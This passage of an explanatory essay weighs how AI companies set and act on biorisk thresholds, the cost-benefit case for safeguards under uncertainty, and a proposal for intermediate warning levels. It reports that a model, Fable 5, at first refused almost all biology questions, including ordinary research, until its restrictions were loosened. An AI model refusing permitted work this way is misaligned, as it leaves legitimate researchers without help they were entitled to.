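Suppose safeguards would prevent harm worth 50 times their cost if the model were over the threshold. They are worth adding if there is more than a 2% chance that it is. If a test left the company 95% confident that the model was below the threshold, the remaining 5% chance would still justify them. Broader safeguards that cost five times as much and prevented the same harm would be worth adding only if the chance were above 10%, so the same test would be enough to rule them out.

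This helps explain why Anthropic treated its two thresholds differently. For CB-1, it acted without being sure the model had crossed the threshold, using classifiers that block a narrow range of questions. For CB-2, it would say the threshold applied only if it judged that the model had crossed it, although that judgement was becoming less clear. In February, it had warned that safeguards against every use relevant to novel weapons could seriously impede beneficial research and might not pass a cost-benefit test. That is a legitimate reason to want stronger evidence, but a company should then say what chance of being wrong it accepts.

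The main argument for acting on uncertainty is that adding unnecessary safeguards does less harm than omitting necessary ones. Unnecessary safeguards inconvenience legitimate users, but the company can relax them, whereas a successful biological attack is irreversible. Trials are also too slow to guide a release, and safeguards take time to build. With Opus 4, Anthropic got practice with classifiers and bug bounties before it had models that worried it more. OpenAI's early statement on Astra led to tighter controls while the company was still testing.

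However, a standard that every leading model fails no longer distinguishes between them. In February, Anthropic's automated tests could still show that some smaller models were below the CB-1 threshold, but the result for its most capable models was already settled. The threshold then works as a permanent rule for large models, and the company has little reason to pay for a trial that might show the rule is unnecessary.

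Permanent caution can hinder legitimate work. Fable 5 initially refused almost all biology questions, including those from people doing ordinary research, and Anthropic later loosened the restrictions. Better evidence about which questions help which attackers would allow narrower safeguards, so it remains useful even after a company has decided to introduce safeguards without it.

Judgement may also become more lenient as companies have more to lose by being cautious. Mowshowitz expects companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act as if a model had crossed it if the model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far, but that the bar for relaxing a rule when a model is about to break it should be much higher.

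*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* observes that Anthropic introduced protections in response to both CB-1 and CB-2 even though it found that only CB-1 applied, and concludes that many real decisions fall between the thresholds. It proposes that companies keep the existing thresholds as firm limits and add warning levels between them, based on which obstacles a model removes for an attacker. Each level could have its own safeguards. For example, if a model helps trained people with one difficult step, the company might limit that kind of help to vetted users without blocking biology as a whole.

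Warning levels would still require someone to judge when an obstacle has gone, but they would divide one very uncertain question into several smaller ones, some of which a trial could answer. For instance, Anthropic could track which kinds of critical failure disappear from its protocol trials as models improve, and learn more from that than from another score above the human average.
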